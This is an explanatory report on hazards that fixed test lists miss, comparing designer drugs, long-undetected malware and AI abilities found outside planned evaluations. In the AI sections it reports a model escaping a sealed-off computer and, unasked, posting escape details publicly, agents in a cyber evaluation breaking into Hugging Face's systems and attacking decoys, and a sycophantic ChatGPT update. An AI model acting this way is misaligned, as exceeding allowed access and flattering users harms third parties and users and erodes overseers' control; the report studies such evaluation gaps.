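The Baltimore samples also contained fentanyl, a familiar opioid, but only about a tenth as much of it as of the sedative. A panel that covered fentanyl and nothing newer could have given a correct positive result, and investigators might reasonably have looked no further. People can miss an unlisted hazard when a test detects a listed one, as well as when it finds nothing.

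### Malware that was already in the archive

On 28 May 2012 Iran's national computer emergency team announced that it had found a spying program called Flame. According to the Maher center's *Identification of a New Targeted Cyber-Attack* (2012), the team had tried 43 antivirus products, and none detected any part of Flame. The team had already given its own detector to selected organisations in early May.

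Kaspersky Lab (2012), a Russian antivirus company, announced the same discovery one day later. Its experts came across Flame while looking for a different, unknown program that had deleted data from computers in Western Asia. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had prompted that investigation. The experts had still not found the other program when Kaspersky announced Flame, which they estimated had been in circulation since March 2010.

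Antivirus companies had possessed copies of Flame for years. In *On Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame*, Mikko Hyppönen (2012) describes how his Finnish company, F-Secure, searched its archive after an Iranian analyst e-mailed him about the program. The archive contained samples from 2010 and 2011 that had arrived through automated reporting, but the system had never flagged them for a closer look. Researchers at other companies found that they had received copies even earlier. Hyppönen called this a failure for his company and the whole industry, and pointed out that they had also missed two related programs, Stuxnet and Duqu, for more than a year each. In an interview for Silicon UK's *Mikko Hypponen*, he acknowledged that Flame might have gone undetected for five years, because a Budapest laboratory had found related files dating from 2007.

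Unlike UCLA, which could do nothing about THG until it had a specimen, F-Secure had specimens but no reason to examine them. Antivirus companies receive far more files than analysts can read, so an automated filter decides which ones a person sees, and any file it passes over looks the same as a harmless one. There were also few victims who could have complained. *The threat from Flamer* (2012), a note from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, estimates that between 100 and 1,000 computers were infected.

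Kaspersky updated its products to detect Flame within weeks of recognising it, after the industry had missed it for at least two years. The products could already detect Flame when the company announced it, one day after the Iranian team reported that no product did.

The new signatures did not detect the next version of Flame. Vice's *Researchers Uncover New Version of the Infamous Flame Malware* reports that Flame's operators shut it down after the exposure and then rebuilt it. In late 2016, someone uploaded files from the rebuilt version, which dated from February 2014, to VirusTotal, a public website that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. None of the scanners flagged them. Researchers at Chronicle, a security company that belonged to Google's parent, found the files only in 2019, when they searched VirusTotal's archive for anything resembling the original Flame.

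In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne uncovered an even older program, Fast16, which altered the results of high-precision engineering calculations. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, dates it to 2005, and Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state. Victims have little to report when a program is designed to make calculations slightly wrong, and researchers identified Fast16 only after 21 years, by searching through old material.

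### How much the cases can prove

Most of the delay in these cases came before anyone noticed the drug or malware. Once laboratories and companies had a specimen and a reason to study it, they needed between a few days and a few months to identify it. This is a reason for AI developers to keep records they can search again later, and to make it easy for staff, users and outside researchers to report an ability that nobody tested for. But there are only a handful of cases, and they are a poor sample because of how they came to be known.

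Nobody knows how many similar cases never surfaced. Testers identified three designer steroids between 2002 and 2005. If half of all such drugs in use eventually come to light, there were about six; if one in ten does, there were about thirty. The histories of norbolethone, THG and madol are equally consistent with either figure. The people closest to the cases had just been surprised and suspected that there were more, but these were informed guesses without numbers. Catlin told the Daily Bruin in 2003 that "there could be more out there that we don't know about", and Hyppönen thought it highly likely that similar attacks were already under way. CNN quotes Gerona's feeling that published counts of new drugs are too low.

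The known cases also tend to be conspicuous ones. Adams and colleagues warn that their samples may over-represent severe poisonings, because most came from hospitals that had received the most heavily intoxicated patients. The same bias affects which outbreaks are discovered. If those 33 people had smoked the same product in 33 different neighbourhoods over a year, each hospital would have seen one drowsy man with a normal drug screen who felt better by the evening, and probably no one would have called the DEA.

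Finally, the recorded gaps are biased towards short ones, because a gap can be measured only once it has closed. In 2012 Hyppönen was dismayed that the industry had overlooked Flame for two years, or perhaps five. Fast16 was already seven years old by then, and researchers did not identify it for another fourteen years.

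## AI abilities and behaviours found outside the planned tests

The comparable record for AI covers less than two years and consists mostly of developers' own accounts. Some cases concern abilities, which are things a model can do when asked, perhaps with some pushing, and others concern tendencies, which are things it does without being asked. Tests miss the two for different reasons, and people discover them in different ways.

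### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break the algorithms that encrypt or sign data. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do this at the level of top experts. When Anthropic launched the model in April, it already knew that Mythos Preview could find errors in almost any software, including encryption programs. Those errors were programmers' mistakes in applying the algorithms. The July findings concerned the algorithms themselves, and a serious flaw in an algorithm would affect every program that relies on it.

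Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and the tests they ran, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes three of the company's own cyber tests. Cybench is a set of puzzles from security competitions, CyberGym asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, and the third test concerns an old version of the Firefox browser. Outside testers added simulated company networks, among other things. None of these tests required the model to find a mathematical weakness in a real algorithm. Cybench came closest because it draws partly on cryptography puzzles with deliberately planted weaknesses, as Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench*. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic used, on each of ten attempts. This perfect score could not show whether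 the model could barely manage the hardest puzzle or could also find flaws that experts had overlooked for years.

Anthropic's own researchers found the ability. One of them worked with the model on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for about $100,000, the model found a weakness that cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. The researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Another researcher had the model work on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), one of the most studied ciphers. Against AES weakened to seven of its usual ten rounds, the model improved on the speed of the best previous attacks by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result threatened any system in use, because HAWK was only a candidate for a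 standard and the attack on weakened AES is still far too slow to carry out.

The AES project nearly produced a false negative. In its first runs, the model gave up because it expected that nobody could improve on the existing work, not because of safety rules. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, and the model then reorganised its search to look for new ideas. After a few more messages, mostly encouragement, it found the decisive idea within days. If Anthropic had included cryptanalysis in its April tests and used ordinary instructions, it might well have recorded that the model could not do this work.

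Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports how encouragement affected results on ExploitBench, which measures how many of 16 steps a model completes in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In one version of the test, a model that stops early automatically receives a message telling it to keep trying. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps without the message and 12.61 with it, a gain of about 7%. In the AES project, by contrast, the model produced a new result only with encouragement. Developers therefore can't assume that the effect they measure on one task will be similar on another.

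Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and the company told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June. So the ability went unnoticed for about four months at most, which is short compared with the years Flame spent in antivirus companies' archives.

Other researchers had already thought of testing for this ability. In May 2025, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) described cryptanalysis as underexplored in evaluations of language models. Two months later, *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of models' cryptography skills. The hazard was missing from some lists but not all, like the drug in the Brooklyn outbreak, which Louisiana had banned two years earlier. Even so, these tests might not have revealed it. According to Fluri and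 colleagues, Maskey's team asked models to decrypt texts, and *AICrypto* uses puzzles with planted weaknesses. Timing would also have been a problem. Anthropic recalls that a year before its findings, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, so a test in mid-2025 would have given a correct negative result that was out of date by the following spring.

### A benchmark built after the discovery

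Anthropic then worked with academics to build CryptanalysisBench, which contains 191 tasks based on real algorithms, mostly from past competitions to choose American encryption standards. Experts already know a practical way to break 49 of the algorithms. They know of none for the other 142, so the benchmark also includes weakened versions. The model submits a program, and the benchmark tests it on a fresh example, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. This saves a great deal of work, since two of Anthropic's researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES result was correct.

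The time needed to check results also limits how many abilities a developer could look for in this way. Examining 50 specialised fields as thoroughly as Anthropic examined AES would cost $5 million in computing, at $100,000 per field, which a large developer could easily afford. But if two people had to spend a month checking each result, every new model would require 100 person-months of expert work. Automatic checking avoids most of this work, but only in fields where a computer can check for success.

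Fluri and colleagues tested five models, which each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 algorithms with known weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, broke the most, and GLM-5.2 broke the fewest. Published attacks exist for all 49, so the researchers read the records of the successful attempts to check whether the models might have remembered them. Many of the models' attacks differed from the published ones, which suggests skill as well as memory. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2, at least a weaker form of the ability that Anthropic had found in a restricted model was already available to the public.

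CryptanalysisBench would have missed the improved attack on AES, one of the two discoveries that preceded it, because its automatic check works only if an attack is fast enough to run. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and put seven-round AES in a separate set of long-term challenges. The benchmark can also produce false positives, because weakening an algorithm sometimes introduces an accidental fault that a model exploits instead. It produces false negatives too, since the models that failed on the 49 algorithms had usually identified the right kind of weakness or attack but used up their budget before they had a working program.

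The published tests did not immediately include cryptanalysis, even after a benchmark for it was built. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, five weeks after the announcement, and all four of its tests of cyber ability concern software. Anthropic wrote in the card that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" from Mythos 5.1. It apparently did not count new attacks on algorithms that are not in use, or on weakened versions of algorithms that are used only at full strength.

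On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release and are adding safeguards to stop models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. Because they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, it is unclear when this testing began, or whether Anthropic was already doing it in September and left it out of the system card. Even so, the statement is good evidence that adding an ability to the tests is worthwhile, because both companies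 found the weaknesses while the models were unreleased.

### Whether cryptanalysis was on the list

A defender of fixed lists could reasonably argue that the lists already covered cryptanalysis. It arguably belongs under cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google include in their frameworks and Anthropic covers in a separate compliance document. On this view, the category was right and only needed another test. The category also helped before that test existed, because Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work after seeing how capable it was with software. This also restricted access to its undiscovered ability in cryptanalysis.

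This protection depended partly on luck. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to limit the release. A model with the same ability that was excellent at mathematics but mediocre at exploiting software might have been released to the public.

Both sides' arguments depend on whether the items on the list are categories or tests. Anthropic's April evaluation covered cryptanalysis as a category but had no test for it. Detecting a hazard depends on the tests, because a category with no relevant test cannot produce a positive result. Categories are still useful for deciding who should look for a hazard and what happens if they find one. In this case, Anthropic's own security researchers went looking.

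### A flattering update to ChatGPT

The best-documented tendency is sycophancy, a model's habit of pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and other internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

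OpenAI took three days to notice the sycophancy in GPT‑4o, whereas the cryptanalysis ability took months to find. Sycophancy appears in ordinary conversation, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No ordinary user would have spent $100,000 to find out whether a model could improve on the best attack on AES. For this reason, tendencies may generally be discovered faster than abilities, but users are exposed to them until they are noticed.

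Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update's mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company also checked how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users tried it in a comparison with the old version. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its written principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but no release test checked for it, much as a sport may ban a steroid that no laboratory can detect.

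The change improved the new version's results in the comparison with the old one, because the comparison relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and people often like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI suspects that training had a similar problem, because the update included a new reward based on users' ratings. The other changes in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, and it thinks they may have caused the problem only in combination. A test designed for something else can therefore count a hazard as an improvement, which is worse than missing it.

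Some of the expert testers had sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and favourable user ratings and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The case resembles that of norbolethone, a steroid that laboratory staff identified by investigating an odd result, but OpenAI set its odd result aside. The testers had not named sycophancy, and holding back a popular update because a few people felt uneasy about its tone would have been hard to justify. But a problem that the planned tests don't cover will often first appear as a vague impression, because nobody has yet defined it or worked out how to measure it.

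OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. The second change may be more useful for unlisted problems, because a sycophancy test detects only sycophancy, while testers' doubts could stop a release over a problem nobody has named yet.

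In the same account, OpenAI said its researchers were studying emotional reliance, in which people come to depend on a chatbot for emotional support, but that this work was not yet part of the release tests. OpenAI had closed this gap by September 2026 at the latest, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed emotional reliance among six categories of test for users under 18. The tests use difficult examples drawn from real conversations and measure whether the model respects the limits OpenAI sets for teenagers. The company had already identified the problem but was slow to turn its research into a test, perhaps partly because the use of ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI noted in 2025 that people were asking it for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. A hazard can grow this way even if the model stays the same, so developers need to revise their lists when usage changes as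 well as when models do.

Sycophancy and emotional reliance are not dangerous capabilities under the developers' frameworks. Both cases are better evidence about how companies choose and interpret tests than about how many severe hazards are missing from their capability lists.

### Misbehaviour during a test

A test of an ability can expose a tendency by accident. In 2026, AI agents working through a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ExploitGym is meant to measure whether a model can exploit known software flaws, not whether it would attack outsiders. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a new test with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys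 in 56% of trials, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never went after them.

Astra's clean result is encouraging, but the test is closely modelled on one incident. A model that ignores these decoys might still misbehave in a setting that looks different, just as signatures for the original Flame did not detect the rebuilt version. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

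Anthropic reports a milder case, in which a test of an early version of Mythos Preview's abilities also revealed a behavioural tendency. A simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both. Then, without being told to, it posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites.

### An ability that the listed tests caught

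OpenAI's listed tests gave it early warning of Astra's skill at cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It did not need a warning from outside, and there was no accident involving Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra with additional safeguards on 3 September, almost four weeks after the first warning.

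Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's experts also asked it to break into a widely used browser and an operating system under laboratory conditions. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into both, taking less than two days for each.

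In these expert assessments, OpenAI chose the targets and the kind of harm in advance but did not specify which flaws the model had to find. A benchmark made up entirely of known flaws could not have shown that Astra met the Critical threshold, which requires a model to find unknown flaws or devise new forms of attack. Tests within a fixed category can therefore produce results that evaluators did not anticipate.

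The tests within a category also need frequent replacement. OpenAI retired two benchmarks it used for the lower threshold because its models had become too good at them. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public benchmark for exploiting software was difficult enough, so the company measured the model by asking it to find new flaws in real programs.

Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, fit the Critical rating less well. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had seen such attacks on targets they described as hardened, so the two groups may have used different definitions or given the model different amounts of help and time. Either way, OpenAI only had to decide in August whether it could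 rule out the Critical level. That standard allows some false positives, which delay a release, in order to avoid false negatives, which could be far more harmful.

Developers also choose which of these cases to disclose. When Astra was announced, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable can reassure governments that the company is careful while also advertising the product. The public record therefore probably includes successes like Astra and failures too visible to hide, such as the GPT-4o update, but omits any abilities that companies discovered late and dealt with quietly.

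The Astra system card covers software in detail but reports no test of cryptanalysis. Three months after the card appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography while testing an unreleased model.

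## Laboratory tests of fixed lists against new variants

Experiments can measure how often a fixed test detects new variants, which case histories can't do because each one starts when somebody notices a miss. Researchers take new drugs or malicious programs that have already been identified, run them through a test designed before they appeared, and count how many it detects. Toxicologists usually add the drug to clean urine or blood, while antivirus testers stop updating a scanner and then run it on malware that appeared later. In these experiments, fixed tests often detect drugs and malware that aren't on their lists, but mainly those that resemble the listed ones.

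### New drugs added to clean samples

The US National Institute of Justice funded one of the broader studies of this kind. In *Comprehensive Forensic Toxicological Analysis of Designer Drugs*, DeCaprio, Hearn and Swortwood (2013) tested 30 designer drugs, most of them chemically related to amphetamine, with 18 commercial immunoassays. They added each drug to drug-free serum or urine at 10,000 nanograms per millilitre, a deliberately high concentration that manufacturers use in their own studies. When a test reacted, they tried lower concentrations to measure the drug's cross-reactivity.

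In the tests for amphetamine and methamphetamine, most of the drugs had a cross-reactivity below 4%. A few had cross-reactivities of 30 to 250%, but manufacturers and earlier researchers had already published similar figures for them. The full set of results makes immunoassays look somewhat worse than they are, because several of the 18 tests were for unrelated substances, including a breakdown product of nicotine, and nobody expected those to react.

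In *Detectability of new psychoactive substances, 'legal highs', in CEDIA, EMIT, and KIMS*, Beck and colleagues (2014) added 45 new substances to clean urine and found that several triggered routine tests. The amphetamine tests reacted most, as one would expect, since many of the new drugs resemble amphetamine. They also tested urine from poisoned patients, after mass spectrometry had identified the drugs the patients had taken. One amphetamine test detected five of the new substances in every patient sample that contained them.

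The results vary much more by drug class than these overall counts suggest. In *Evaluating Cross-reactivity of New Psychoactive Substances (NPS) in Human Whole Blood*, Cieri, Mohr and colleagues (2024) tested five classes, each with an immunoassay for an older drug or drug class.

| Class of new drug | What the test was for | Cross-reactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl analogs | Fentanyl | 8% to 178% |
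| Other new synthetic opioids | Morphine | None |
| Benzodiazepines | Benzodiazepines | 36% to 263% |
| Hallucinogens | Phencyclidine (PCP) | 57% to 151% |
| Stimulants | Amphetamine | None, apart from one drug at 3,354% |

The single stimulant that reacted would trigger the amphetamine test at about a thirty-fourth of the concentration needed for amphetamine itself. However, a high cross-reactivity percentage does not guarantee detection, because it only compares the new drug with the old one. A test that detects the old drug only at high concentrations will usually have the same limitation with the new one. The hallucinogens produced no reaction at concentrations up to 10 nanograms per millilitre, and Cieri's team obtained the percentages in the table only by testing concentrations up to 1,000 nanograms per millilitre.

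### Why some classes react and others don't

Fentanyl analogs are variations on a single molecule, so an antibody that fits fentanyl will often fit them as well. The other new opioids have similar effects on the body but differently shaped molecules. *Nitazenes*, a review of one such family, reports that routine opioid immunoassays are largely ineffective for most of its members for this reason. Tests for cannabis likewise generally miss synthetic cannabinoids that do not share its chemical backbone. A new drug can therefore have the same dangerous effects as a known one but none of the features that an antibody recognises.

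Krasowski and Ekins (2014), in *Using cheminformatics to predict cross reactivity of "designer drugs"*, tested how well structure alone predicts cross-reactivity. They used a computer to score how similar several hundred drugs were in structure to the target of each immunoassay, then compared the scores with published laboratory results. For two tests aimed at newer stimulants, the similarity score separated the drugs that cross-reacted from those that didn't with few errors. In a test for a synthetic cannabinoid, every compound with a cross-reactivity of at least 1% was structurally similar to the target, but so were 30 of the 65 compounds with lower cross-reactivity. The method helps a laboratory decide which new drugs to test first, but the laboratory still has to test them.

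A fixed test can work well on new drugs that closely resemble the old ones, as designer benzodiazepines do. *Detectability of designer benzodiazepines in CEDIA, EMIT II Plus, HEIA, and KIMS* (2016) covers 13 of these drugs and reports generally high cross-reactivity in all four brands of immunoassay. The drug whose structure differed most from the others reacted most weakly. Urine from patients confirmed the results, and it also appeared to contain breakdown products that added to the reaction, which are absent from a clean sample containing only the pure drug. The two brands that include a step to undo the body's alteration of the drug reacted most strongly. The same alteration contributes to the missed benzodiazepines described earlier, so a drug may be either easier or harder to detect in a clean sample than in a patient's.

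Manufacturers can make a new immunoassay for a class of drugs that existing tests miss, though the new test may detect little else. *Evaluation of nitazene immunoassay test strips for rapid in-situ detection of nitazene* describes strips that gave no positive result with any of 93 other drugs and cutting agents, including 26 opioids from other families. This is good for a test meant to identify nitazenes, but someone checking a powder for any dangerous opioid needs the old tests as well. The strips also respond poorly to some nitazenes, and *Nitazenes* warns that a negative result can give users a false sense of safety.

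The amount of cross-reactivity a laboratory wants depends on its job. DeCaprio and colleagues note that employers who screen staff for a few specified drugs want a test that reacts to nothing else, because a false accusation does serious harm. A laboratory investigating an unexplained death would prefer a test that reacts to anything similar. An AI developer is more like that laboratory when deciding whether to investigate further, and more like the employers when deciding whether a fixed commitment applies.

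### When the second step has a list too

DeCaprio and colleagues also prepared 22 serum samples whose contents the analysts did not know. An immunoassay designed for two stimulants in the "bath salts" family detected 10 of the 11 samples that contained drugs from that family, and the one it missed contained very little of the drug. Mass spectrometry found drugs in four samples that would have passed as negative on all 16 immunoassays, because none of the antibodies fitted those drugs.

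Even with the more exact instruments, the analysts could not identify every compound. When they compared an untargeted recording with a library of known drugs, they missed only the compounds that were not in the library.

This makes cross-reactivity less useful than the percentages suggest. A new drug may trigger an amphetamine test, and the laboratory will send the sample for confirmation. According to DeCaprio and colleagues, the laboratory generally cannot identify an unknown designer drug without a suitable reference sample or a very broad method. If it finds none of the drugs it knows, it may well record the first result as a false positive, even though the first test detected a drug that wasn't on its list.

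### Antivirus scanners without updates

Antivirus testers can make their experiments more realistic by using malware that appeared after the scanner's last update. *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012), from AV-Comparatives, an organisation that compares security software, tested 18 products with the signatures they had on 1 March 2012. The testers gave them 4,138 new malware variants that appeared around the following day. The products had no internet connection, so they could not get newer information from their makers' servers. They had to rely on loose signatures and on heuristics, which are general rules about features that malicious programs tend to share.

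The products detected between 47% and 95% of the variants by scanning alone, with a median of about 80%. Higher detection rates did not always come with more false alarms on a separate set of harmless files. The product that detected the most variants also raised the most false alarms, 149, but the two with the lowest detection rates, 47% and 51%, raised the next most, 64 and 79. Another product detected 90% with only nine false alarms. Better rules evidently matter at least as much as looser ones for detecting unknown malware.

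These detection rates apply to lists about one day old. AV-Comparatives had used longer gaps in earlier years but shortened them because companies had begun to issue frequent updates. It says the shorter gaps raised detection rates. It tested only malware that was already widespread, which excluded targeted programs such as Flame.

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) tested 13 products, using signatures from 7 March, on 1,200 malware samples that first appeared shortly afterwards. The products' protection scores ranged from 57% to 98%, and they had between 1 and 16 false alarms. The scores are not directly comparable with the 2012 scanning results, because they include malware that a product stopped only after it had started to run and behave suspiciously. AV-Comparatives also gave half credit whenever a product asked the user what to do. One product blocked 851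 samples by itself and asked about 348 others, so it scored 85%. If the user had always made the wrong choice, it would have blocked 71%.

Antivirus companies objected that these tests cut products off from online services that customers normally use. AV-Comparatives called this a marketing excuse. In June 2012, more than three months after the freezing date, some products that relied heavily on online services still missed many of the samples. AV-Comparatives explained that these services mostly hold lists of known malware, so they can seldom classify a completely new file.

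The tests seem to have stopped. AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists ten, dated from 2009 to 2015. The closest current figures come from AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), in which 20 products scanned 10,000 samples in March. Without an internet connection, they detected between 56.1% and 98.6% of the samples, and 91.2% on average. With a connection, the average rose to 96.8%, and to 99.79% when the testers also ran any files the scans missed. False alarms ranged from 2 to 54 per product, and the product with the lowest offline detection rate had the most.

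These figures show how much protection a customer loses without a connection. They don't show how well the products would detect something new, because the products had their latest updates and the testers had stopped collecting samples about a month earlier, so the companies had time to add the malware to their lists. The figures are therefore not evidence of an improvement on 2014.

### The dispute over Cyveillance's figures

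Cyveillance, a company that sold web intelligence, produced a much lower estimate. It found that antivirus products detected, on average, less than 19% of malware on the day it appeared and only 61.7% after 30 days, according to The Register's *Anti-virus defences even shakier than feared*. Luis Corrons of Panda Security, whose product was not in the study, replied that Cyveillance had tested only signatures, the oldest part of an antivirus product, and ignored the methods that companies had added because signatures were not enough.

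David Harley of ESET, whose product was in the study, accepted that antivirus software alone does not protect people adequately but called the study's method flawed. He argued that 1,708 samples were too few for precise claims when laboratories received tens of thousands of malicious files a day, and that Cyveillance had not indicated whether it weighted the samples by how common they were.

Harley's objection about sample size is the weaker of his two. If Cyveillance had drawn its samples at random, 1,708 would be enough to estimate the average detection rate to within about two percentage points, and AV-Comparatives used only 1,200 in 2014. But there is no reason to believe the samples were a random selection of the malware people encounter, and a larger collection chosen the same way would have the same fault. Corrons's objection also matters, since a product that misses a file with its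 signatures may catch it another way. The 19% is therefore best understood as an estimate for one component of the products on one set of files, and it does not necessarily contradict AV-Comparatives' 47% to 95%.

### Malware classifiers and the calendar

Many newer scanners use classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to distinguish malicious software from harmless software. A classifier has no explicit list of signatures, but its training examples play a similar role. The way researchers usually tested classifiers hid how much these examples mattered.

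In the usual method, called cross-validation, researchers shuffle their collection, divide it into, say, ten parts, train the classifier on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until every part has served as the test. Shuffling mixes the years, so a classifier may be trained on a program from December and then tested on a close relative from the previous March. In real use, the later program would not be available for training when the earlier one appeared.

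Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the malware and most of its alarms are correct. Two well-known classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83 on shuffled data, but 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years.

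Pendlebury and colleagues found that testing on an unrealistically high proportion of malware also inflates scores. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 64% of its alarms are right. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same classifier raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so more than 99% are right. One of the published classifiers, trained mostly on malware, scored 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were.

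The corrections also changed which classifier looked best. The one with the highest published score did worst on later apps, and a third classifier, based on deep learning, held up best over the two years. A test on familiar items can therefore be wrong even about which tool is better for unfamiliar ones.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the test period in *TESSERACT*, the enlarged version of the study. They trained classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on later apps until the end of 2018. One classifier's average F1 score fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. Over the first two years it missed 3,716 malicious apps and raised 596 false alarms. When the researchers raised the share of malware in its training data from about 10% to 95%, it missed 466 but raised 13,978 false alarms, or about four additional false alarms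 for each additional detection.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Its best classifier, trained on the first two years, missed about 2% of malware from the same period, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 onwards. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between years. The classifier's false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so someone who checked only the alarms would have seen fewer mistakes even as it missed more malware.

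The decay isn't always this fast. Kan and colleagues found it less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 score of EMBER, a standard classifier for Windows programs, fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 as the test files became about 18 months newer. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) shows that the same classifier can do well or badly depending on where in time researchers divide the data, an effect it calls "temporal luck", and recommends averaging over several divisions. TESSERACT's finding that scores fall over time is secure, but other classifiers may lose less than a third of their score in two years.

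AI evaluators already follow the calendar rule in some cases, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from newer software flaws. A developer could also copy the antivirus experiment by keeping a set of evaluations unchanged and checking it against abilities discovered later. If the models with a new ability had not stood out on the frozen tests, those tests failed to detect that ability. So far there is about one such comparison, between Mythos Preview's Cybench score and its later results in cryptanalysis, and one case can't establish whether scores on listed tests generally predict unlisted abilities.

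### New families and files that everyone missed

A program can be new because it is the latest version of a known family or because it belongs to an unknown one. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) tested both cases in *EMBER2024*. They trained a classifier on a year's worth of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. When they set it to flag no more than 1% of harmless files, it detected about 94% of the malicious ones. They picked out 2,709 test files from 75 families absent from the training data. They also collected 6,315 files that roughly 70 antivirus products all missed at first but several detected a month or more later.

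On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary later files, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the files that every product had missed. The first score isn't comparable with the others because this measure falls when malware is rare, and malware made up half of the files in the first test but about 2% or less in the other two. The other two scores can be compared more safely, since the classifier did much better on the new families even though they made up a smaller share of their test than the missed files did of theirs.

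Joyce and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises new versions of known families well and new families less well, which matches the pattern in the drug tests. The result for the files that other products had missed is more worrying, because the classifier also had trouble with them. Tests developed separately can evidently miss the same things, as the immunoassays did with DeCaprio's four samples, so a developer that adds more benchmarks of a similar kind may gain less coverage than their number suggests.

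### Samples that somebody has already identified

The detection rate in a laboratory test depends on how many samples of each kind the experimenters include. If an immunoassay detects every drug in one family and none in another, a researcher who tests ten drugs from each will report a detection rate of 50%. The same immunoassay would detect 90% of poisonings in a town where nine tenths involve the first family and the rest the second, but only 10% if those proportions were reversed. A ban on the first family could reverse them without any change to the test. For the same reason, the four missed samples among DeCaprio's 22 do not mean that hospitals miss 18% of poisonings. The researchers had also intended to use authentic specimens, but could obtain only five, from a sheriff's office in Florida.

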